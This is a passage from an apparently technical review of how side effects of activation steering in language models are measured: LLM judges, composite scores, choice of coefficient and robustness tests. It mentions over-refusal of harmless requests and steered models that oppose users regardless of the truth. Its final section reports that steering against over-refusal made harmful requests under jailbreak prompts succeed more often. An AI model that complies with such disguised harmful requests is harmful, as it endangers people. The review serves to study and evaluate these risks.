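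AxBench avoids this by leaving truth out of its fluency rubric, but none of its three ratings measures whether a reply contradicts itself. The fluency judge is given the reply without the user's instruction. The relevance judge rates only whether the reply matches the instruction's topic, regardless of grammar or coherence, and the concept judge also ignores logic. For example, a model might give this advice on storing a wooden ladder: "Keep it indoors, because rain protects the wood. Never keep it indoors." Both sentences are grammatical and on topic, so the reply could get top marks for fluency and relevance.

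The same gap could inflate the score of a harmlessness vector. A stock refusal is short and grammatical, so a model that refused every request would do very well on fluency.

### Why AxBench's combined score is not a cost

AxBench combines the three ratings into one score. If C is the concept rating, R the relevance rating and F the fluency rating, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

combined score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

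If any rating is 0, the combined score is 0. This stops a method from winning by filling its replies with the concept and nothing else. Here are some invented replies:

| Reply | C | R | F | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered: a good answer without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Steered: a hint of the concept, awkward wording | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Steered: a hint of the concept, fluent | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
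| Steered: the concept is clear, awkward wording | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Steered: broken text about the concept | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The best-written reply gets a combined score of 0 because the model wasn't steered toward the concept. Steering can raise that score from 0 to 1.2 even when it halves the fluency rating. In the last row, a ruined reply also scores 0. The combined score is a reasonable way to find settings where steering works and the text is still usable, but the difference between the unsteered and steered scores doesn't measure damage.

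Low averages are just as ambiguous. On AxBench, adding the difference between average activations, the idea behind CAA, got a mean combined score of 0.24, compared with 0.89 for prompting. The vectors may have failed to produce the concept or produced it in bad text, and we can distinguish these cases only by looking at the separate ratings. When Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, relevance fell steadily for every method, while in the earlier layers the concept rating rose and then fell.

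Yang and colleagues use the combined score to choose a steering strength and to test how well an effect carries over to other languages. For side effects, they treat the concept rating as the benefit and measure the drops in fluency and relevance separately, each relative to the unsteered model.

Results from Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, show how much the total can conceal. Their method trains small additions to a model's attention weights, so it is not activation steering in the sense used here, but they score it on AxBench against prompting. For Gemma-2-2B:

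| | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.74 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| MetaSteer | 1.42 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

The combined score rose by almost half while relevance dropped by 0.30 on a two-point scale. A user who wants their question answered might prefer the method with the lower combined score.

The combined score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues calculate the harmonic mean for each reply and then average the results. The totals that Jafari and colleagues report equal the harmonic mean of the three averages, which can be much higher. Suppose half of the replies are fluent but lack the concept (0, 2, 2) and the other half mention it in broken text (2, 2, 0). Every reply has a combined score of 0, but the three averages are 1, 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. This may partly explain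 why prompting on this model scores 1.05 in Jafari and colleagues' table but only about 0.7 in Wu and colleagues' original results.

The fluency ratings in the table are also low for prompting, even though it doesn't edit the model's activations. A likely reason is that AxBench's template for writing these prompts calls for the concept to appear even where it seems out of place. A sentence about rental services in the middle of a recipe is awkward however well the model works, so a low fluency rating on AxBench can come partly from the intended change. On another benchmark in the same study, where models express personality traits, every model scored at least 4.99 out of 5 for fluency with both methods, which is too close to the maximum to tell which method produces better writing.

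### Checks against human readers

Several studies have compared LLM judges with people. One of them, *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026), is about diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right.

| Study | What people rated | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | AxBench-style ratings | 5 raters, 30 replies each | correlation 0.58 (between people: 0.57) |
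| Macocco and colleagues | fluency, 0–2 | about 1,200 replies | linear kappa 0.62 |
| Macocco and colleagues | instruction following, 0–2 | the same replies | linear kappa 0.456 |
| Zhou and colleagues | fluency | 100 texts, 2 raters | 73% agreement with the raters' consensus (between people: 66%) |
| Izawa and colleagues | which of two replies is more coherent | pairs with very different scores, 3 raters | 91.7% agreement |
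| Gao and colleagues | hallucination, refusal and sycophancy | 180 replies | correlation 0.927 |
| Jafari and colleagues | steered text | 50 outputs, 1 rater | intraclass correlation about 0.70 |

The numbers in the last column measure different things on different samples, so they don't show that Gao and colleagues had a better judge than Macocco and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues' figure shows that the median of three judges can tell how sycophantic a reply is. It doesn't cover coherence, which may be harder to judge. Correlations also tend to be higher when a sample includes very different replies, and their sample included several behaviours, models and steering strengths.

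Kappa is sensitive to the sample in another way. It compares the average gap between two sets of ratings with the gap that would arise if the same ratings were paired at random:

kappa = 1 − (observed gap / gap expected by chance)

Macocco and colleagues report how often the judge and the human raters differed by 0, 1 or 2 points. The observed gaps below are calculated from those counts, and the chance gaps from the published kappas.

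| Rating | Exact agreement | Observed gap | Gap expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 83.5% | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 84.5% | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Instruction following | 68.8% | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The judge gave the same rating as people slightly more often for fluency than for the concept, and its fluency ratings were also closer to theirs on average, yet kappa is much lower for fluency. The fluency ratings varied less, so more of the agreement could have come about by chance. Kappa is therefore the better guide to whether the judge can separate better replies from worse ones, while the percentages measure how often it gives the human answer.

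People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can do. The correlation of 0.58 looks poor until one sees that pairs of people reached only 0.57. If each person's rating is a shared opinion plus independent error, the judge's correlation with the shared opinion is higher than its correlation with any one person:

0.58 / √0.57 ≈ 0.77

On that assumption, the judge does about as well as an extra human rater, but such a rater would not be very reliable. In the diffusion study, the two annotators' kappa was only 0.24. Macocco and colleagues' raters agreed much better, with an average kappa of 0.82, but that average covers all their measures and only 30 shared examples, and the raters were the paper's own authors.

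### Obvious collapse and mild damage

Izawa and colleagues' human readers compared only replies with very different scores, so their agreement with the judge is weak evidence that it can correctly order replies with similar scores. The table shows how often a judge would put two replies in the right order if its score equaled a reply's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points.

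| True difference in quality | Correct order |
|---|---|
| 60 points | 99.8% |
| 20 points | 83% |
| 5 points | 59% |

The same judge's accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to close to guessing, depending on the test. The 91.7% agreement is a little disappointing, because people disagreed with the judge on about one pair in twelve even though its scores for the two replies differed by at least 50 points. The rubric may explain this, since the judge could give a low score to a clear reply full of invented facts that a reader might still find perfectly coherent.

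In the diffusion study, agreement on fluency was at least 78% at the highest and lowest scores but only 55% at the middle score, which mildly damaged text would probably receive.

Averaging over many replies reduces random error of this kind. With 200 steered and 200 unsteered replies, an error of 15 points per reply leaves an uncertainty of only about 1.5 points in the difference between the averages. A true loss of five points would therefore be detectable, provided that the replies themselves don't vary too much. Most of the studies discussed here report averages, so their conclusions are more reliable than the agreement on single replies would suggest.

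A judge that gives the same high mark to every readable reply is a worse problem, because scoring more replies won't fix it. Macocco and colleagues found a similar pattern in their instruction-following ratings. In 176 cases, the judge gave the top rating of 2 where a person gave 1. Many of these replies merely elaborated on the prompt. For example, when asked to "Explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief" instead of explaining a particular one. If steering produced more replies like this, human ratings would fall but the judge's would hardly change.

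Such leniency would cancel out if it raised the steered and unsteered scores equally. But when both sets of replies get a 2 and only the unsteered ones deserve it, the leniency has raised only the steered score.

Missing ratings can also bias a comparison. When Macocco and colleagues steered models away from toxic language, their judge's safety training often kept it from returning an instruction-following score. They don't break down which replies went unscored, but the most toxic ones probably did. If so, steering that reduces toxicity would change which replies enter the average, and the steered and unsteered scores would cover different prompts. Anyone evaluating harmlessness should report how many ratings are missing in each condition.

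An average coherence score, like Raj's average loss on arithmetic, doesn't show how the damage is spread. The five-point drop under Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector could mean that every reply became slightly worse, or that six of the 112 replies fell to zero. The share of replies below a fixed score would distinguish the two.

The damage a judge misses matters more when researchers use its scores to choose settings. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) set the strength of its CAA baseline by searching for the largest coefficient at which GPT-4o-mini still rated replies coherent. If the judge detects only severe damage, this kind of search will choose a coefficient that causes as much mild damage as the judge lets through.

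*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses a coherence judge to select the replies its steering method learns from, and compares methods at high levels of coherence. This sensibly avoids crediting a method for strong effects in incoherent text. But the judge then influences both training and evaluation, so faults it misses in the training replies could pass into the steered model, and the judge could miss them again in the evaluation.

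### A judge that failed its test

In SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues decided in advance how closely the labels from their judge, Gemma-3-27B, had to match human labels before they would rely on it. Three people labelled 1,368 replies from Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite for truth, coherence, relevance, repetition and several other properties, and the team compared the judge's labels with the majority labels.

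The judge's labels were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's uses of a label that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro-F1 averages F1 over all labels, counting rare ones as much as common ones. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.562, below the required 0.80. For at least one of the main labels its F1 was zero, meaning that it never applied that label correctly.

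The overall figure covers all the labels together, so it doesn't show how well the judge assesses coherence in particular. The judge did even worse at labelling whether a reply was true, the label that matters most for steering toward honesty, with a macro-F1 of 0.405. It had already labelled 246,528 replies, but Luo and colleagues downgraded those results to exploratory findings and based their conclusions about written replies on the human labels.

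The three human raters agreed on the coherence of every reply, but this means very little because they judged all but one of the 1,368 replies coherent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement whose maximum is 1, was 1.000. If they had judged that one reply coherent too, the labels would not have varied and alpha would have been undefined.

These replies also could not have tested how well a judge detects incoherence, because all but one were coherent. A program that labelled every reply coherent would have been right 99.9% of the time, but its macro-F1 for coherence would have been about 0.50 because it would have missed the one exception.

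The ratings are probably uniform partly because the replies were short. Luo and colleagues stopped every reply after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and 99.996% of Qwen's replies and 97.7% of DeepSeek's reached that limit, so the raters almost always read only the opening of a reply. If steering adds a 0.5% chance of a ruinous mistake at each token, as in the earlier calculation, 78% of replies fail within 300 tokens but only 27% within 64.

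But even 27% would have produced hundreds of incoherent replies, so the cap can't be the whole explanation under that assumption. Luo and colleagues also steered gently, choosing every coefficient to keep the KL divergence on neutral prompts at about 0.1, and their sample included unsteered replies. Whatever the explanation, the result can't show that the same vectors would leave a full-length answer coherent, and they say that it doesn't extend to long texts.

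Other studies also judge fairly short passages. AxBench replies stop at 128 tokens, and those in Macocco and colleagues' study stop at 100. AxBench calls the text a "sentence fragment" and tells the judge to ignore completeness, so the cut-off doesn't count as a fault. But the judge then can't penalise a reply that would never have ended, like those Raj found in Llama 3.1 after thousands of tokens.

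### What can be said for the scores

For many purposes, the judge only has to be reliable at the ends of the scale. No plausible error in the judge could explain the collapse in Izawa and colleagues' recycling example. But disagreement in the middle of the scale weakens a claim that one method preserves coherence better than another because it scores 91 instead of 88.

Another objection is that a judge may favour text resembling its own. Gao and colleagues take the median of three judges, which limits the influence of any one of them, and Ghasemi and colleagues rescored a complete set of results with a second, independent judge. If judges from different companies rank the same steering settings in the same order, the ranking is unlikely to result from a preference for one company's style.

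But judges that agree can share a weakness. If two models both give top marks to any grammatical reply, they will agree perfectly even when the reply contradicts itself. A shared rubric makes this more likely, since both judges will disregard whatever it excludes. A second judge is a useful check on the first one's quirks, but it can't replace human ratings of the kind of damage being measured.

Before steering the model, an evaluator can test whether the judge detects small losses of coherence. The evaluator can take a few hundred good replies from the unsteered model and damage each one slightly, by repeating a sentence, reversing two steps in a set of instructions or contradicting an earlier statement. The replies should be as long as the ones users will read. The judge then scores the original and damaged versions separately, without being told which is which, and people rate a sample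 of both to confirm that the damage is noticeable. If the judge's average score is nearly the same for both versions, a stable coherence score after steering is no evidence that the model has avoided that kind of damage.

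## Why is a result at one steering coefficient misleading?

Exam scores, perplexities and coherence ratings all depend on how strongly the researcher steers. A vector that leaves them unchanged at one coefficient can make them much worse at another, and readers can't tell from the coefficient alone how strong the steering was. Researchers also often choose the coefficient after seeing the results, which can make side effects look smaller than they are.

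### What a coefficient measures

A coefficient α means little without the length of the vector v that it multiplies, since doubling v and halving α leaves the steering unchanged. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) scaled their vectors to length one and tried coefficients up to 300. Panickssery and colleagues gave the CAA vectors for different behaviours the same length at each layer, but did not scale them to length one, and mostly used coefficients near 1. We can't tell from the coefficients alone which group steered more strongly.

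The length of the activations matters too. It varies with depth and between model families, so the same added vector can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out. Relative steering strength takes both lengths into account:

η = ||αv|| / r

Here ||αv|| is the length of the added vector and r is the typical length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Raj estimates r by averaging over calibration text. If v has length 5 and α is 4, the added vector has length 20. When the activations typically have length 100, η is 0.2. At a later layer where they typically have length 400, the same vector and coefficient give an η of 0.05.

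Comparing models at the same raw coefficient can produce a false trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With one raw coefficient and a fixed layer, the effect grew steadily with model size, suggesting that larger models were easier to steer. But the length of the unscaled vector varied between 12% and 27% of the activations' length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient produced different relative strengths. The trend disappeared when the researchers corrected the units, the measure of the effect, or the choice of layer and strength. Their final estimate is compatible with a moderate upward trend but doesn't establish one.

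With a fixed layer and a relative strength of η = 1, the share of concepts that passed the test for successful steering still jumped between 25% and 88% from one model size to the next. When the researchers chose the layer and strength for each model, using concepts that were not in the final test, the share stayed between 71% and 100%.

η is also limited because r is an average, and activation lengths can vary between prompts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found little variation on TruthfulQA, where the standard deviation of the lengths was at most 8.5% of the mean in the later layers of its four main models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) also found fairly uniform lengths in Llama and Qwen models, but much more variation in Gemma. A single coefficient therefore steers some Gemma prompts noticeably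 harder than others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* avoids this by scaling each addition to the length of the activation it changes.

The other limit is that equally strong interventions can have very different effects. Raj's random vectors had the same length as his CAA vectors but barely changed the target behaviours. Even with vectors built to change specific traits, a coefficient of 1 might move one trait about twice as far as another, according to *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026). Comparing methods therefore requires knowing how much each intervention changed the target behaviour, as well as its strength, η.

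### More steering can mean less of the behaviour

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception and imitations of public figures. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and had an LLM judge rate the replies. As the coefficient increased, most of the behaviours grew stronger up to a low or moderate value and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

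The trait score can rise and then fall as the steering coefficient increases, so two coefficients on opposite sides of the peak can produce the same score, with much more damage at the larger one. An evaluator who tests only the larger coefficient would conclude that producing the trait causes heavy damage, although the smaller coefficient gives the same score with much less.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain a similar rise and fall in the probabilities of individual tokens. In their simplified model, steering shifts the vector that represents the preceding text, and the logits depend linearly on that vector. Each token i therefore has a fixed push mᵢ, and its logit becomes zᵢ + αmᵢ. Applying the softmax and differentiating gives

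dpᵢ/dα = pᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)

where m̄ is the average push over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its own push is above this average. But stronger steering shifts probability towards the tokens with the largest pushes, which raises the average. Most tokens eventually fall below it and start to lose probability.

Here is an invented case with three tokens. Their starting logits are 0, 2 and 3, and their pushes are 2, 1 and 0.

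| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly pushed token | 4% | 16% | 42% | 71% | 88% |
| Moderately pushed token | 26% | 42% | 42% | 26% | 12% |
| Token with no push | 71% | 42% | 16% | 4% | 1% |

If the moderately pushed token is a natural way to express the behaviour, increasing the coefficient helps at first but eventually makes that token less likely. At large coefficients, the model writes the strongly pushed token almost every time, which may be one reason heavily steered models repeat themselves.

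Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model the peak also depends on the preceding text. One coefficient can be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. Bas and Novak found that the best coefficient can also depend on how much data went into the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at lower coefficients than vectors built from many.

### When two methods change places

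A trade-off curve plots side effects against the intended effect as the coefficient varies, so readers can compare two methods at the same benefit instead of at the same coefficient. The table gives an invented example in which two methods both make a model more honest but lower its exam accuracy. It shows the coefficient each method needs for a given gain in honesty, and the resulting loss in accuracy.

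| Gain in honesty | Method A: coefficient | Method A: accuracy lost | Method B: coefficient | Method B: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 1 point | 2 | 3 points |
| 20 points | 2 | 3 points | 4 | 4 points |
| 30 points | 3 | 9 points | 6 | 6 points |
| 40 points | 4 | 20 points | 8 | 9 points |

Method A has smaller side effects for small gains, and method B does for large gains. If the side effects change linearly between rows, they are equal for the two methods at a gain of about 22 points. Correct measurements would therefore support A in a paper that reports only the second row, and B in one that reports only the third.

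Testing both methods at a coefficient of 4 would be even more misleading. A loses 20 points of accuracy and B loses 4, so B looks five times safer. But A also produces twice the gain in honesty, and this test doesn't show which method would lose less accuracy for the same gain.

A model's benchmark scores can fall sharply as the steering coefficient rises. Soo and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with four methods, including CAA, at coefficients from 0 to 200, and tested it on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. Scores stayed close to the unsteered model's below about 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and approached zero beyond that. A researcher could therefore judge the same vector harmless or ruinous, depending on whether they tested it at 40 or at 120.

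### Choosing the coefficient after seeing the scores

Measuring side effects at many coefficients and reporting only the smallest loss tends to understate the damage. Suppose that nine coefficients all lower accuracy by exactly three points, and that each measured loss has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The smallest of the nine measured losses will average about 1.5 points, half the true loss. If the researcher tested the chosen coefficient on new questions, the average loss would be three points again.

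The bias is usually smaller than this because researchers tend to test every coefficient on the same questions, which makes the errors similar across coefficients. It also shrinks as the number of questions grows. But it consistently makes the method look better than it is, and an ordinary confidence interval around the chosen score doesn't correct for it.

Researchers choose coefficients partly by their side effects. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) rejected some of the most effective coefficients because the model did worse on side-effect checks at those settings. This is a sensible way to find a usable setting, but if the published side-effect scores come from the same checks, they will tend to be too favourable.

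Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in SteerScope, their evaluation suite. When they need a single strength for each method, they pick the one with the highest AxBench combined score on the full set of evaluation prompts, which they say may make the results somewhat optimistic.

### Raj's test of a frozen choice

Raj separates choosing a setting from testing it. For each of his four models and seven behaviours, the procedure runs as follows:

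1. Choose the layer by its effect on the target behaviour alone. Raj scans every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1, then tries nine coefficients from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one.
2. At the chosen layer, measure the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag at each coefficient. Keep a coefficient only if the lower confidence bound on all three benchmarks stays within a loss budget of one, three or five percentage points.
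3. From the remaining coefficients, pick the one with the largest effect on the behaviour. A coefficient of zero, meaning no steering, is always allowed.
4. Freeze the layer and coefficient.
5. Retest on new questions. The setting survives if the lower confidence bound on the behavioural gain is above zero and all three benchmarks meet the budget again. If it fails, Raj does not choose another.

Counting both steering directions, there were 56 choices to make under each budget.

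| Loss budget | Choices with a nonzero coefficient | Survived the retest | Survival among nonzero settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Almost all the failures under the one-point budget were on the benchmarks, so retesting only the behaviour would have missed them. The behavioural effect persisted in 23 of the 24 nonzero settings, but only nine settings met the budget again. Across all budgets, the average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the questions used to select the coefficient and 0.124 on new ones, so selection barely inflated the measured benefit.

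As Raj cautions, sampling error may explain some of the failures at the one-point threshold, because a setting has to pass on three benchmarks. If a setting had a 72% chance of passing each benchmark again, independently of the others, it would have only a 37% chance of passing all three. A failed retest therefore means that the evidence no longer supports the claim, but the true loss may still be under one point.

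The percentages also leave out the cases where Raj's rule chose not to steer. Of all 56 choices under the one-point budget, 16% led to a nonzero setting that survived, compared with 71% under the three-point budget. These figures are more useful to a developer who wants to know how often steering will be possible. The higher rates under looser budgets don't mean the settings are safer, since those budgets permit more damage.

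The results also varied by model. Under the one-point budget, four of Mistral's five nonzero settings survived, but none of Llama 2's three did.

The procedure fixes the layer before measuring any side effects, so it could miss a neighbouring layer that gives slightly less of the behaviour with much less damage. The budget also limits losses only on the benchmarks it includes, as the drop in written arithmetic showed.

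### SteerScope's full sweeps

SteerScope (Yang et al., October 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. The intended effect, taken from AxBench, is to bring one of 500 concepts into a reply. One of SteerScope's 15 metrics measures this effect, and eleven measure side effects. The other three measure how well the steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

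The researchers ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths and plotted the average of the eleven side effects against the intended effect. In the main comparison, they end each curve where the intended effect peaks, because steering more strongly past it increases the side effects and reduces the intended effect.

Side effects generally increased with the intended effect. One of the methods with the strongest results learns how strongly to steer each token and acts at every layer. At its selected strength, it raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, on a two-point scale. It also worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 11% of their possible range in the smaller model and 12% in the larger.

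At low strengths, some methods improved scores they were not meant to affect. Soo and colleagues had seen similar gains on MMLU-Pro and suggested that weak steering might act as helpful noise. Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors and ran MMLU again on the smaller model, and the gains disappeared or turned into losses. Noise should help about equally in either direction, so this favours their explanation that the steered concept and the tested ability are entangled. This test doesn't settle what caused the MMLU-Pro gains, which came from a different layer and only ten questions per subject category.

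The ranking of methods also depended on which side effect the researchers measured. The rankings agreed more on the larger model, but even there the rate of refusing harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most other measures, so a method that preserves knowledge well may still make the model refuse too much. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rankings agree less on the smaller model because it already fails many of the harder questions, which leaves less performance for steering to damage.

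SteerScope varies the steering strength but not the layer. Methods that steer at a single layer always use layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger. Raj found that the best layer differs between models and sometimes between behaviours, so some of these methods might do better at another layer. The curves show what each method can achieve at that layer, and the task is quite unlike steering towards honesty.

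### What an average of eleven costs hides

Yang and colleagues draw one curve per method by expressing each of eleven side effects as a share of its measure's possible range and averaging them with equal weight. An average of 0.10 could mean that every measure worsened by 10% of its range, or that one worsened by its full range and the other ten by 1%.

A serious safety problem can therefore barely change the average. If steering makes 22% more jailbreaks succeed and changes nothing else, the average rises by only 0.02, which small improvements on other measures could cancel out.

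Weighting the measures equally also makes some failures count more than others that are just as bad. A model that loses all of its exam knowledge might fall from 70% on MMLU to the 25% expected from guessing, which adds 0.04 to the average. A fall in fluency from a perfect rating to the lowest adds 0.09. The choice of measures also gives some kinds of side effects more weight, because five of the eleven measures concern safety and reliability, five concern abilities, and only one concerns language quality.

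Some measures may even improve when steering breaks a model. A model that writes gibberish gives no usable help to someone requesting dangerous instructions, and a model that guesses at random shows little consistent social bias. Evaluations would probably count both changes as safety gains, which would partly offset lower scores on other measures.

To check whether their comparison with prompting depended on how they weighted the measures, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. The result held in at least 88% of the draws, even when a few measures carried most of the weight. This is good support for one comparison between methods, but a developer who is mainly worried about jailbreaks should still look at the jailbreak curve, which the paper reports separately.

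### When one setting is the right thing to test

A good reason to test a single coefficient is that a deployed system often uses only one. *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* describes adding the vector with one fixed coefficient at every token as the most common form of steering. An operator who has already chosen a coefficient has little use for the side effects at others, but needs to know whether the chosen one will keep working when users write unusual prompts.

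Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test steering at a fixed coefficient in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They compare four ways of building steering vectors, including CAA, on eight behaviours with lettered answers. For each model and method, they choose the coefficient that gives the strongest control on separate calibration data, then keep it fixed. A method passes if it controls the behaviour under normal conditions, loses no more than two points of accuracy on general benchmarks, and keeps at least 80% of its control under the worst change in conditions. The changes include a system prompt that assigns the model a role, digits instead of letters for the answers, and questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

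Keeping the coefficient fixed is right here because adjusting it for each kind of prompt would hide failures that an operator's users would encounter.

The table shows CAA's results for refusal. Control is the average probability of the intended answer. Base64 was the worst condition in every case.

| Model | Normal conditions | Worst condition | Share kept | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | No |
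| Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | No |
| Gemma 7B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | Yes |

Gemma is the only model that passes the robustness test, but under Base64 it chose the intended answer less often than Llama 2 7B, which fails. Gemma keeps a larger share of its control because it had less control under normal conditions. A method with no effect, which gives a probability of 0.50 under all conditions, would keep 100%. The robustness result therefore means little without the result for the separate requirement of control under normal conditions, which none of the four models met for refusal.

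Another problem with the Base64 test is that the models may have been unable to read the encoded questions. Across two methods, two behaviours and four models, all 16 reported probabilities lie between 0.46 and 0.51, about what a model would get by guessing between two answers. Giving the same encoded questions to the unsteered models would help to show whether the steering failed or the models couldn't read them.

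The way Ding and colleagues choose the coefficient also limits what their results can show about side effects. Their formal rule is to pick the coefficient that gives the strongest control, regardless of side effects. When they steered refusal in Llama 2 7B with inference-time intervention, they therefore used a coefficient of 20, and scores on the general benchmarks fell by an average of 11 points. The method fails at that setting, but a coefficient of 10 might have given nearly as much control with much less damage. They acknowledge that a single setting doesn't capture the full trade-off between control and side effects.

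A fixed-setting test is therefore the right one for an operator's decision about a particular model, vector and coefficient, provided that the changed conditions resemble real use, but it shouldn't be used to call one method safer than another. Developers need a sweep to choose the setting and a retest at that same setting to confirm it.

Evaluators should also consider the sweep when choosing which coefficient to freeze. When several coefficients give similar control, Ding and colleagues prefer one whose neighbours also do well. The same reasoning applies to side effects. In Soo and colleagues' tests, a coefficient of 45 would have looked safe, but scores fell steeply just above it. Activation lengths vary in Gemma models, so the same coefficient effectively steers some prompts more strongly than others. A somewhat lower coefficient would slightly weaken the intended effect but leave more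 room for that variation.

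## Which side effects do the usual tests never look for?

Sweeping the steering coefficient shows how each measured side effect grows, but it can't reveal damage to behaviour the evaluator never tested. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reviewed the evaluations behind 12 steering methods and benchmarks. Eight checked fluency or general ability. Only two checked behaviour closely related to the target, one of them only in part, and none tested whether that behaviour stays intact under unusual or hostile prompts.

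### When the user is right

A vector against sycophancy should make a model correct users who are wrong. But a vector that makes the model contradict every user would do just as well with those users, so Buchan also tested true statements. Luo and colleagues built this check into SteerCheck. They took 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user is wrong about the fact and one in which the user is right.

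The mirrored prompts make it possible to separate two effects. Suppose that steering adds an amount c to the score for the correct answer by making the model more factual, and shifts it by an amount o by making the model oppose the user. Opposition helps when the user is wrong and hurts when the user is right:

change with wrong users = c + o

change with right users = c − o

If the score rises by 0.30 when users are wrong and falls by 0.20 when they are right, then c is 0.05 and o is 0.25. In a test with only wrong users, the whole 0.30 would look like a gain in honesty, although five sixths of it is opposition. Real effects may not be exactly additive, but measuring both changes is much more informative than measuring either one alone.

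Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways. One method scored complete answer choices, and the other compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation, adjusted for length. When the user was wrong, steering improved both models' scores under both methods. The researchers allowed scores to fall by at most 0.10 when the user was right, but only Qwen's answer-choice score stayed within that limit. The other three scores fell further, which suggests that the vectors made the models oppose the user rather than correct errors.

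Even Qwen improved only in its average score. When the user was wrong, the number of facts on which it preferred the correct choice fell from 51 of 64 to 50.

### What the models wrote to the same users

Luo and colleagues also had both models write replies to these prompts. They used the human raters' labels to judge whether each reply got the fact right, because their automatic judge had proved unreliable. The table shows the change in the share of correct replies, in percentage points, with a one-sided 99% lower bound in brackets.

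| Model | Wrong users | Right users |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 (4.7) | +3.1 (−6.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 (−9.4) | 0.0 (0.0) |

Passing required a lower bound above zero when users were wrong and above −10 when they were right. DeepSeek met both conditions, and Qwen met only the second.

This nearly reverses the result from the scores, where only Qwen passed and DeepSeek seemed to have learned to disagree. The two findings about DeepSeek are compatible if steering weakened its preference for the correct answer when the user was right, but not enough to change what it wrote. The same vector might produce wrong replies on harder facts, where that preference is weaker to begin with.

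The bound of exactly zero for Qwen looks more certain than it is, because steering changed none of the outcomes in the 64 cases where the user was right, and resampling those data always gives zero. If the true rate of new errors were 7%, a sample of 64 would still contain none about 1% of the time. The replies were also capped at 64 tokens, so they can't show whether a steered model would stick to a correction over a longer answer.

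### Refusals that hold until someone disguises the request

Steering toward helpfulness raises a similar problem. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce these refusals. They used five methods, including the difference in average activations that CAA is based on.

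They took care to protect the refusals that users of a safe model would want. Among the examples of behaviour to strengthen, they included plainly harmful requests answered with a refusal. They also chose the coefficient that gave the widest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. They then tested three things:

- general ability, using MMLU, GSM8K and perplexity
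- refusal of plainly worded harmful requests
- refusal of the same kind of request under adversarial prompts (jailbreaks)

The last test combined 25 adversarial prompts with 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 cases. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, gave the replies safety scores, where 1 means it found no harm. The table shows the results for the difference in averages, before and after steering.

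| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
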